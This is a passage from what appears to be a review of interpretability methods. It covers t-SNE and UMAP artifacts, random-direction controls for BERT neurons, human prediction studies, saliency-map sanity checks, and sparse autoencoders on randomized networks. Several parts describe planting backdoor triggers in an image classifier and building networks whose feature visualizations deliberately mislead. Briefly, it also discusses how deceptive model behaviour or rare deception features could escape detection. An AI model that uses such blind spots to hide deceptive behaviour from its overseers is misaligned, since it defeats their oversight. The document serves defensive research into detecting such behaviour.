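t-SNE can also hide outliers, which is perhaps the most serious problem for anyone looking for rare behaviour. Bergam and colleagues proved that no finished t-SNE map can show one point extremely far from the rest, whatever the data. They tested PCA and t-SNE on 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with those of ordinary customers. If a model behaved deceptively in 1% of conversations, a t-SNE map could hide those conversations in the same way, even if the model's activations in them were unusual.

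### Maps that look the same every time

Both methods involve randomness, so a natural check is to run them again. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each, at the default settings. The map changed a lot for some datasets. For a dataset made of circles in three dimensions, the number of clusters and outliers varied from run to run, so two analysts with the same data and settings could have reached different answers.

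The opposite and more worrying result came from points drawn from a three-dimensional Gaussian, which has one dense centre and no other structure. The maps were almost identical on every run, yet they showed patches of higher and lower density that the distribution doesn't have. Rerunning UMAP changes its random choices but not the sample, so any chance pattern in the sample reappears. An analyst who reran UMAP to guard against its randomness would have become more confident in a false pattern.

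Nylund and colleagues suggest running the projection several times, adding a little noise or leaving out some points each time, and then taking each point's median position. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patterns without much effect on standard measures of map quality. Adding more noise or leaving points out made the maps worse at showing which points are close neighbours. This seems a useful routine check, but every run still starts from the same sample. New inputs are a stronger test of whether a clump belongs to the network, and data simulated without clumps show what false clumps UMAP can produce.

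### Comparison data that keep the simpler structure

Simulated data can be too simple to test whether a pattern is real. Neuroscientists met this problem in recordings from many brain cells at once. In monkeys reaching for a target, the joint activity of cells in the motor cortex appeared to rotate when plotted in a suitable plane. But the researchers had chosen that plane by searching for rotation. Each cell's activity changes smoothly over time, cells are correlated with one another, and similar reaches produce similar activity. A search for rotation might find it in any data with these properties.

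Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, tested this explanation by generating artificial recordings that kept the averages and the correlations across times, cells and reaching conditions, but were otherwise as random as possible. Shuffling everything would have destroyed the smoothness and the correlations along with any rotation, so the real recordings would have stood out for uninteresting reasons. Elsayed and Cunningham ran the same search for rotation on the real and artificial recordings. The rotation in the real motor cortex data was stronger than the averages and correlations alone would produce.

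A researcher could test an arc or a loop in a language model's activations the same way. The artificial datasets should keep the similarity between activations at neighbouring words and the correlations between units, and the researcher should repeat the whole projection on each dataset. If the arc or loop is just as clear in the artificial data, those two properties are enough to explain it.

Even if the real display stands out, a few outliers may be the cause, as they may have been with the dialyzers. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* describes rare activation vectors that inflate the variance along certain directions, and it excludes from its measurements vectors whose length is more than five standard deviations above average.

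## Human studies of activation displays

A list of top-activating sentences is easier to compare with chance than a map is, because the comparison doesn't require a simulation. A researcher can replace the neuron with a random direction or fill the list with randomly drawn sentences. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) used both controls, and its annotators judged each list without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or randomly drawn.

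### One neuron, three labels

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences came from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of text from Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. For each sentence, they recorded a vector of 768 activations from the final layer.

The problem first appeared with neuron 221, where the sentences that activated it most followed different patterns in different collections of text. In the Quora collection, they asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. In one of the Wikipedia collections, they began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Anyone who had looked at only one collection would have seen a clear pattern,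 such as song titles in Quora, and had no reason to doubt it.

### Real lists and random lists

To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators ten sentences at a time. The annotators marked whether at least three of the sentences shared a pattern, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length, and which sentences fitted it. Two annotators judged each list. They knew which collection the sentences came from, and the paper's wording suggests that the annotators were the researchers themselves.

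| Source of the ten sentences | Lists | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the ranking for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Top of the ranking for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Random draw | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

The 14% for random sentences is a low estimate of how often people see patterns in them, because it counts a list only if two people agree that it has a pattern. At least one annotator found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random lists, or 52%. The rate for a single annotator may be the most useful, since many researchers work alone when they label neurons. Annotators reported a pattern in 19 of their 58 judgments of random lists, or 33%, which is close to the highest rates in the experiments with faces in noise.

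These reports may have described the sentences accurately, since ten random sentences from Wikipedia may well include three about wars. But activations played no part in choosing the sentences, so the pattern is not evidence about the network.

The patterns annotators found in random lists were also weaker, covering about five of the ten sentences on average, compared with almost seven for neurons and for random directions. Requiring more sentences to fit would therefore have removed some of the false reports, but it wouldn't have helped to tell neurons from random directions.

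Some annotators found far more patterns than others. One found 23 in 40 lists, and another found 40 in 25 lists. They didn't all judge the same lists, so differences between the lists could explain part of this variation.

### What each comparison tests

Comparing neurons' top-activating sentences with random sentences tests whether sorting by activation groups similar sentences. The gap between 80% and 14% is too large to be luck, even in a small sample, so sorting clearly does group them, and the annotators were not simply imagining patterns in the top-activating lists.

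Comparing neurons with random directions tests whether the patterns people see depend on the neuron itself, and here there is no sign that they do. A neuron's list would probably stand out in a lineup with 19 lists of random sentences. If the other 19 lists came from random directions instead, an observer would have little chance of picking it out. A researcher who ran only the first lineup could conclude that BERT's neurons stand for concepts, even though a random mixture of all 768 neurons gives lists that look just as good.

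Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to what they call local semantic coherence. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and two sentences with nearly the same vector get nearly the same score on every direction. If a question about song lyrics has the highest score on some direction, other questions about song lyrics will probably be close behind. The list of top-scoring sentences has a clear theme even if moving along the direction doesn't generally lead to more sentences about songs.

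They checked this by measuring distances between vectors. If the theme comes from a neighbourhood, the top ten sentences should be about as close to one another as each is to its ten nearest neighbours. They scored the overlap between the two sets of distances on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.026 for directions where annotators found a pattern and 0.010 where they didn't (p = 0.0004). The difference supports the explanation, but both averages are low, so the result doesn't show that it accounts for every pattern.

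The same idea explains why labels changed from one collection to another. The four collections occupy regions of BERT's activation space distinct enough that a simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy. The far end of a direction therefore falls in a different neighbourhood in each collection. Across the four, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, after merging descriptions that meant the same thing. It's unclear how many neurons this average covers. The 25 neuron lists are split 5, 8, 6 and 6 among the collections, so they may come from fewer than 25 different neurons.

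A few unusual sentences also appear in the top-ten lists of many neurons. One Quora question about a line in a Dr. Dre song was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The 1% of Quora sentences that lay farthest from the rest took up 48% of all the top-ten places. A reader of these lists may think that several neurons have related functions when the lists only share outliers. Outliers don't fully explain the illusion, though, because the researchers still saw it after removing the most distant 10% of sentences.

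In a separate analysis, the researchers did find evidence that some of BERT's neurons are related to particular words. They sorted each collection by a neuron's activation, divided it into five equal groups, and counted how often a given word appeared in each group. If the word were unrelated to the neuron, the count would rise or fall steadily across all five groups only 1.7% of the time. Depending on the collection, 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs showed a steady change, and 1.9% did so in all four collections. If the collections were independent, fewer than one in ten million unrelated pairs would show a steady change in all four. The words that most often changed steadily were common ones such as "can", "is" and "if", which few people would think to look for in a list of ten sentences.

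### How much weight the BERT study can bear

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that Bolukbasi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Standard formulas give 95% intervals of about 59–93% for neurons, 65–93% for random directions and 4–32% for random sentences. The data are consistent with neurons doing anywhere from about 20 percentage points worse than random directions to almost 20 points better. The true uncertainty is probably larger because lists can share sentences.

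How often the annotators found patterns also depended on the collection. In the novels, both annotators found a pattern in only 5 of the 12 top-activating lists, compared with 42 of 46 in the other three collections. Researchers who used only the novels might have concluded that most of BERT's neurons are uninterpretable.

The annotations also cover only one model and, apart from an informal look at two earlier layers, only its final layer. Random directions may not do as well as neurons in other models or layers, and researchers have disagreed about whether they do in image networks.

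### Are single units special in image networks?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the images that most activated single units, and those that most activated random directions, in a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, which was trained on photographs. In both cases, the images in each set had something in common, such as a diagonal stroke or a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations. They supported this with example images, but used no independent raters and did not count how many sets lacked a pattern.

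Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion with an automated measure. They used a large set of images with 1,197 labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, where the location of each labelled item is known.

1. For each unit, mark the places in all the images where its activation is in the top 0.5%.
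2. For each label, take the area where the marks and the label overlap, and divide it by the total area covered by either.
3. If the best result is above 4%, count the unit as a detector for that label.
4. Count how many different labels the layer's units detect.

They applied this to the 256 units in one layer of AlexNet, then rotated the layer at random, which replaces the units with 256 random directions at right angles to one another. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. When they retrained the later layers on rotated activations, the network classified scenes almost as accurately as when they retrained on the original ones (51.7% against 51.9%). But the number of different labels detected fell by 80%.

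Both results can be correct because the papers measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images with the highest activations, while Zhou and colleagues scored each unit on the whole dataset. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the top image patches for a rotated direction consistently showed heads, but across the dataset the direction overlapped less with the label "head" than the best single unit did. A viewer who saw only the top patches could easily have missed this difference.

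The 80% drop is in the number of different labels found. That number would fall if many rotated directions detected the same few things, or things not on the list of labels, so the drop doesn't mean that four in five random directions are meaningless. Human raters checked the labels given to single units, but the paper reports no human ratings of the rotated directions.

Units may also matter more in some layers than in others. AlexNet sets negative totals to zero separately for each unit, which treats units differently from other directions. The final vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues took from BERT do not come directly from such a step. This difference is a plausible reason why units looked special in AlexNet but not in BERT, but none of these experiments tested it.

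### Predicting activations instead of describing them

In the BERT study, annotators never had to use the patterns they reported, so their claims about a neuron could not be proved wrong. In a stricter test, people predict how strongly a unit will respond to inputs they haven't seen, and researchers check the predictions against the network's actual responses. Suppose someone studies neuron 221's list of Quora questions and then chooses which of two Wikipedia sentences activates it more. If they look for song lyrics, they will probably do no better than guessing. Someone relying on an imagined pattern would also do no better than guessing.

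Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran such a test on the image classifier Inception V1. Participants looked at reference images for a unit and then picked which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time when the references were feature visualizations and 92% of the time when they were ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit. With the photographs, participants were also faster and more confident when they answered correctly. With no references, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

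So feature visualizations convey real information, but less than plain photographs do. The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second one, with 23, gave the same ranking. It also showed no significant difference between experts and lay people. The chart experiments left open whether knowing about neural networks makes people better at reading displays. It didn't seem to help on this task, though a sample of 23 could easily miss a modest advantage.

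In each trial, one new photograph came from the images that activated the unit most and the other from those that activated it least. This makes the task about as easy as it can be, because participants can pick a dog over a blank sky without knowing whether the unit responds to dogs' eyes, their fur or animals in general.

### Covering up part of an image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) gave participants a more precise task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different area. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eyes should pick the copy with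 the eyes visible.

Participants were right 68% of the time with feature visualizations, according to the paper's abstract (the results section gives 67%). They were right 66–67% of the time with other kinds of reference image, including ordinary photographs. Participants who saw no reference images were still right 60% of the time.

People who saw no visualization could beat guessing because some parts of a photograph are more likely to matter than others, whatever the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is visible is correct about 63% of the time. Feature visualizations seem to add 18 points compared with guessing, but only about 8 compared with seeing no visualization. Each group had 50 people recruited online. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants.

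### Larger networks and harder questions

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found that neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to interpret. They tested this because later networks have more units to divide among concepts, which might make them easier to read. They repeated the task with two new photographs on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Feature visualizations were less useful than photographs throughout.

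They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more strongly than about 99% of images do. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were feature visualizations, which they tested on only one of the two networks. People did not reliably understand the same units in the harder version as in the easy one.

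Lists of top-activating examples have a serious limit. People can learn from them what happens at the very top of a unit's range and still know little about the rest. Anyone who wants to use a unit as a warning sign would also need to know what it does at moderate activations.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) reran the easy version on two of the nine networks, replacing the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 rather than the expected 50%, so the baseline for the easy version is above 50%. Colin and colleagues suggest that participants worked by elimination. The display still included the images that activated the unit least, so participants could reject the photograph that resembled those.

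ResNet-50 had higher raw accuracy than ViT-B/32, 83% against 80%, but ViT-B/32 was further above its own baseline, so correcting for the baseline reverses their ranking. Researchers testing other displays also need to measure the score people get without useful information, because the theoretical chance level may be too low a baseline.

| Task | Score without a useful display | Score with one |
|---|---|---|
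| Pick the strongly activating photograph (Borowski and colleagues) | close to 50%, no references | 82% with feature visualizations, 92% with photographs |
| Pick the less harmful patch (Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) | 60%, no references | 68% with feature visualizations, 66–67% with other references |
| Pick the strongly activating photograph, ResNet-50 | 60.0%, uninformative references | 83% with photographs |
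| Pick the strongly activating photograph, ViT-B/32 | 53.6%, uninformative references | 80% with photographs |

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with two new tasks. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a sparse autoencoder's latent to be active. Chance was defined as the photograph's average activation, so a person who always clicked on the main object might still score above chance. In the other, participants described the latent in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Participants reported the most confidence for DINOv2, but it ranked last of the six vision models on how well they predicted the location and how closely their descriptions agreed. Six models provide only weak evidence about confidence in general, but the result fits the BERT study, where convincing patterns did not indicate whether a neuron was special.

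Accurate predictions show that a label works on new inputs, but not that the unit is more interpretable than a random direction. Similar images probably have similar vectors in these networks, as similar sentences do in BERT, so people might predict a random direction well too. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) notes that the human accuracy data covered only single neurons, and uses a simulated observer to compare neurons with other directions. Running this comparison with people, with random directions mixed in among the units, would combine the strengths of the BERT study and the prediction task.

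### Recovering a planted trigger

Nobody knows for certain what most units in a network respond to, which makes it hard to measure how often people miss something. To avoid this problem, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, retrained an image classifier so that 12 chosen triggers each caused a specific mistake. For example, the network often labelled a photograph as a cicada if it contained a fork. Four of the triggers were small patches, four were visual styles (such as wood grain) and four were everyday objects.

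They then used nine methods to synthesize or assemble images that should reveal each trigger. For each method, 100 people saw the images and chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

People's average accuracy with a single method ranged from 12%, which is no better than guessing, to 47%. With all nine methods together, it was 49%, but this varied widely by type of trigger. People identified the everyday objects 81% of the time on average, the patches 58% and the styles only 7.5%.

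Results also varied within a single method. With one kind of feature visualization, 97 of 100 people identified a smiley-face patch, but none identified the wood-grain style. Guessing would have produced far more correct answers for wood grain, so either the images suggested one of the wrong answers or people rarely choose wood grain whatever they see. Showing the same options with visualizations from a network without a trigger would help distinguish these explanations.

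The study doesn't include such a comparison, so it measures something like power but not the false positive rate. Every question had a right answer, and participants could not reply that they saw nothing. A real investigator would not have a list of eight candidates or know whether there was a trigger to find. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to create especially strong associations, which may make them easier to find than ordinary faults. Success rates in practice could therefore be much lower than 49%.

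### The experiment still missing

A search of research papers posted online in 2025 and 2026 found no study that puts activation displays in a lineup, and none in which people rate latents from trained and randomized networks without knowing which are which. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares latents from trained and randomized networks using automated scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses automated scores, but it randomizes parts of the sparse autoencoder instead of the network.

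Several teams have run blind ratings of latents, but without including latents from a randomized network for comparison. For *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters judged 342 latents from two types of sparse autoencoder, without knowing which autoencoder each came from. For *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five people rated latents from 81 autoencoders of three types, again blind, and gave all three types similar ratings. Similar ratings could mean that the three types are equally good, or that raters find most lists of top-activating texts interpretable, whatever produced them. Bolukbasi and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations only because they included random directions, which got ratings similar to those of neurons. Adding latents from a randomized network would have taken the other teams little extra work.

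Human ratings can detect some differences. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), paid raters scored latents as significantly more interpretable than neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, randomly chosen latents averaged 52.8, while two sets of latents that the researchers had linked to particular tasks averaged 62.3 and 81.5. But without a score for random directions or random texts, it's hard to know whether 52.8 is high.

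Agreement between raters doesn't show that a pattern is real, because two people who read the same ten sentences about song lyrics will both notice the topic. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of interpretations of 40 latents, and their pass-or-fail decisions matched for 92.5% of them. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators also agreed on most top-activating lists, including 27 of the 33 from random directions.

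For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two members of the research team inspected 30 latents from each autoencoder together. They write that they expect some of their judgments to be false positives, but they don't estimate how many. Other recent user studies compare ways of presenting a unit. *VITAL* (2025) tested feature visualizations on 58 people, and Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, tested whether structured descriptions help people understand a language model's features. Studies like these can show which display is clearer, but not whether the direction displayed is more meaningful than a random one.

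## Running interpretability methods on randomized networks

When Bolukbasi and colleagues replaced BERT's neurons with random directions, the lists of top-activating sentences looked just as meaningful. Researchers can test a whole interpretability method in a similar way, by applying it to a network that cannot contain the mechanism in question and checking whether the result is still convincing. If it is, a similar result from the real network is not evidence of the mechanism.

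### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling (*Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*). In this kind of study, researchers test each small volume of the brain, called a voxel, for a change in signal while the subject looks at the photographs. At a threshold of p < 0.001, the salmon had a cluster of active voxels in its brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

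A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass that threshold by chance. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained. Studies at the time often left out this correction. Of 260 brain-scan studies that the journal *NeuroImage* published in 2008, 67 did not report one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* borrows the term "dead salmon" for any analysis that produces an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its simplest example is a BERT model with random weights. Some patterns in the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive (p < 0.05), though these correlations would probably not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

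Other cases are harder because a randomized network, unlike a dead fish, does respond to its input, as in the earlier example of beach and forest photographs. Correcting for the number of tests won't remove real differences in those responses, so researchers also have to compare the trained network with randomized ones.

### Saliency maps that ignore the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) drew saliency maps (heatmaps over an image) for a trained image classifier. They then replaced its weights with random values one layer at a time, starting at the output, and redrew the maps after each step. By the end, nothing the network had learned was left, so a map that depended on what it had learned should have changed.

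| Method | How it scores each pixel | After randomizing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output would change if the pixel changed | Map changes |
| GradCAM | A similar calculation for the last convolutional layer, giving a coarser map | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, but setting negative values to zero on the way back through the layers | Almost no change |
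| Guided GradCAM | The two previous methods multiplied together | Almost no change |
| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Looks similar, but the signs change |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients averaged between a blank image and the real one, then multiplied by the difference between the two | Looks similar, but the signs change |

The last two methods show how judging maps by eye can mislead. They multiply pixel values by gradients. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel has the value zero, so the map shows the shape of the digit whatever the network's weights are. With a photograph of a bird, the outline was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. But the signs of the map's values, which distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it, stopped matching the original map almost as soon as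 the top layers were randomized.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorized over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as relevant, and the researchers thought an analyst could also mistake some maps from other methods for legitimate ones. An edge detector, which uses no network, also produced images very similar to some of the saliency maps.

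Later papers disputed what the weight-randomization test can establish. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that a method's result on the test depends on the images used. In a photograph of a single bird, a trained network should use the bird, but the bird also contains most of the edges, so a good saliency map may look like an edge map. The researchers therefore made images containing several objects and trained different networks to identify different ones. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the test in 2018, passed it on these images. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those it produced for a random network.

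A method may also pass too easily. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results depend on how the weights are randomized, and suggests that random weights can make gradients noisier. If so, a map could change only because it became noisier, and that change would be little evidence of whether the original map was right.

A method that fails the test on one set of images may still work on others, and passing doesn't prove that a method's maps are correct. Even so, judging a map by eye is unreliable, because a bird can remain visible in maps from a network that has lost most of what it learned.

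### Feature visualizations that show the wrong thing

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which they knew what a unit responded to and made its feature visualization show something else. One unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images, so that the unit receives a feather detector's signal for photographs and a donut detector's signal for synthetic images. A feature visualization is synthetic throughout optimization, so it ends up showing a donut.

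When they did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They used a different method on another network to give all 512 units in a layer nearly the same visualization, without changing that network's accuracy.

Ordinary networks are unlikely to contain such circuits, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified image classifier, Inception V1. They made a visualization for each unit in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known category, such as cats. They then fed these images back through the network and compared the activations with those for photographs. They scored similarity on a scale where 1 is typical for two photographs of the same category and 0 is typical for photographs of different categories. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the score was close to 0, which means the activations for the "cat" visualization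 resembled those for cat photographs about as little as the activations for airplane photographs did. The score rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which inputs activate a unit most and least does not guarantee useful predictions about other inputs, unless we already know a great deal about the unit. Real units may be easier to predict than this worst case. In a study by Borowski and colleagues, for example, participants using feature visualizations did much better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, which seems consistent with both results.

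### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the test on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
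- **Fully randomized:** every weight matrix replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the original.
- **Randomized except for the embeddings:** the same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent each token (a word or word fragment) at the input and output.
- **Untrained:** the model as it was before training began.
- **Noise control:** the trained model, but with a new random vector for each token every time it appears, so that even the word "cat" has no consistent representation.

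For each of 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder, a large language model wrote an explanation based on the texts that activated the latent. The model then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens highlighted in other texts had activated the latent. The auto-interpretability score is the probability that the model rates a correctly highlighted example above an incorrectly highlighted one, so guessing would give 0.5.

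For the largest model, the trained and randomized versions had similar scores, while the noise control was close to chance. The scores alone were therefore not enough to tell which autoencoders came from a model that had learned language.

The gap was wider for the smallest models, whose randomized versions scored noticeably lower. This agrees with an earlier study of one-layer language models, in which the scores did separate trained models from random ones. Another study found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is different because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare in the data the way many language concepts are.

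The trained and randomized models differed in how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. The entropy is 0 if all of a latent's activation falls on one token, and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones, as we would expect if later latents represent more abstract ideas. In the randomized models, it tended to be lower and did not rise, so many of the latents probably responded to only one or two tokens.

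But entropy can't replace the auto-interpretability score, because it was consistently high for the noise control, whose latents were close to meaningless. A latent that responds to many different tokens could represent an abstract idea or nothing at all, so researchers need both measures.

### What success on a random network means

Heap and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder could be correctly describing simple structure that a random network passes on from its input, so these results don't prove that sparse autoencoders invent patterns.

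A little algebra shows how. Suppose that the input to a layer is a combination of concept directions f₁, f₂ and so on, and that most of the coefficients are zero for any given text:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …

Multiplying by any weight matrix W, including a random one, gives

Wx = a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂) + …

The multiplication changes the directions but not the coefficients. If a₁ was nonzero only for texts about cooking, it still is, and an autoencoder may find a latent that activates on those texts. This argument doesn't cover the nonlinear steps in real layers. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that the structure seemed to persist through these steps, and that random networks could even make their input look sparser. They did not determine how much each effect contributed to the results for Pythia.

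The noise control scored close to chance, which supports this interpretation. If any plausible explanation could get a high score, the control should have scored well too. The scores therefore measure whether an explanation predicts a latent's activations.

The dispute is partly about what a high score shows. Suppose that a latent in a randomized network activates only on the word "poison". The label "activates on the word poison" is accurate and deserves a high score. But if a researcher finds the same latent in a trained model, the score doesn't support the conclusion that the model has learned what poison is. Accurate labels of this kind would defend sparse autoencoders against the charge of inventing patterns, but they don't make high scores evidence of learning. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in randomized ones, only that average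 scores can fail to show the difference.

### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues left the language model alone and randomized part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder determines how strongly each latent activates, and the decoder gives each latent a direction, which it uses to rebuild the original activation vector. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with one of three restrictions:

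- The decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values.
- The decoder's directions could move, but only a limited distance from their random starting values.
- The encoder's directions stayed at their random starting values, so that training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
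| Accuracy at identifying a concept from single latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Score for editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |

A score of 0.87 is far above the 0.5 that guessing would give on this test. But the close results come mainly from the second restriction, which is the mildest. It let each direction move up to 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a layer with 2,304 units, where two random directions are almost at right angles. The encoder, which determines which texts activate a latent, was also free to learn. A latent could therefore have a sensible list of top texts even if its decoder direction had barely moved.

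The stricter versions did worse. With the encoder's directions frozen, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. With the decoder's directions completely frozen, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The comparison of 0.87 with 0.90 is good evidence that the interpretability score depends little on the decoder's exact directions, but much weaker evidence that random latents are as interpretable as learned ones.

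Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them in each example. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

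This second experiment measures power rather than false positives, and its result is perhaps more worrying for safety. If real models behave like the artificial data, an autoencoder could reconstruct activations well and still miss a rare feature linked to deception. But the artificial features occurred independently of one another, and features in real models probably don't. The results also depend heavily on the type of autoencoder. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three types recovered almost none.

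Even measures of feature recovery need a random baseline. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested several such measures on random codes that had no connection to the true features. One common measure matches each true feature with the learned code that correlates with it best. With n examples, a chance correlation is typically about 1/√n. The largest of m such correlations is roughly √(2 ln m / n), or 0.43 for 10,000 codes and 100 examples. With 10,000 examples, it falls to 0.04. More data solves this problem, but it would not remove the structure that a random network passes on from its input.

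### A p-value from random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test. A researcher chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy on examples it was not trained on, and calculates it for the trained network. They then repeat the whole analysis on B randomized networks. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

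If 3 of 100 randomized networks match or beat the trained network, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, it is 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest possible value with 100 networks.

This is the same argument as the lineup, except that a score replaces the observer and 19 randomized networks replace the 19 null panels. The 1 added to the numerator counts the trained network.

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 randomized networks.

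The researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained probes to classify the sentiment as positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on randomized versions of BERT. The later layers did show an upward trend.

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. A random network preserves some information about which words are in a sentence, and a probe can do quite well by detecting words such as "awful". The experiment may also have had too little statistical power to detect a modest advantage from training.

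In the part-of-speech test, probes had to identify nouns, verbs and so on from BERT's activations for individual tokens in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, and only those layers did significantly better than the randomized networks. Much of the information is in the token itself. For example, "the" is almost always an article, so a probe that recognizes the word doesn't need grammatical information from the network.

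**Geography.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. This time, the researchers randomized the layers but kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after passing through random layers. The last layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations, though the paper describes the improvement as slight. (With 100 networks as a comparison, even a small improvement can be many standard deviations if the networks' scores barely differ.)

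| Task | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomized networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Every layer does much better | No layer does significantly better |
| Parts of speech | Probes do well, best in the middle layers | Only the middle layers do significantly better |
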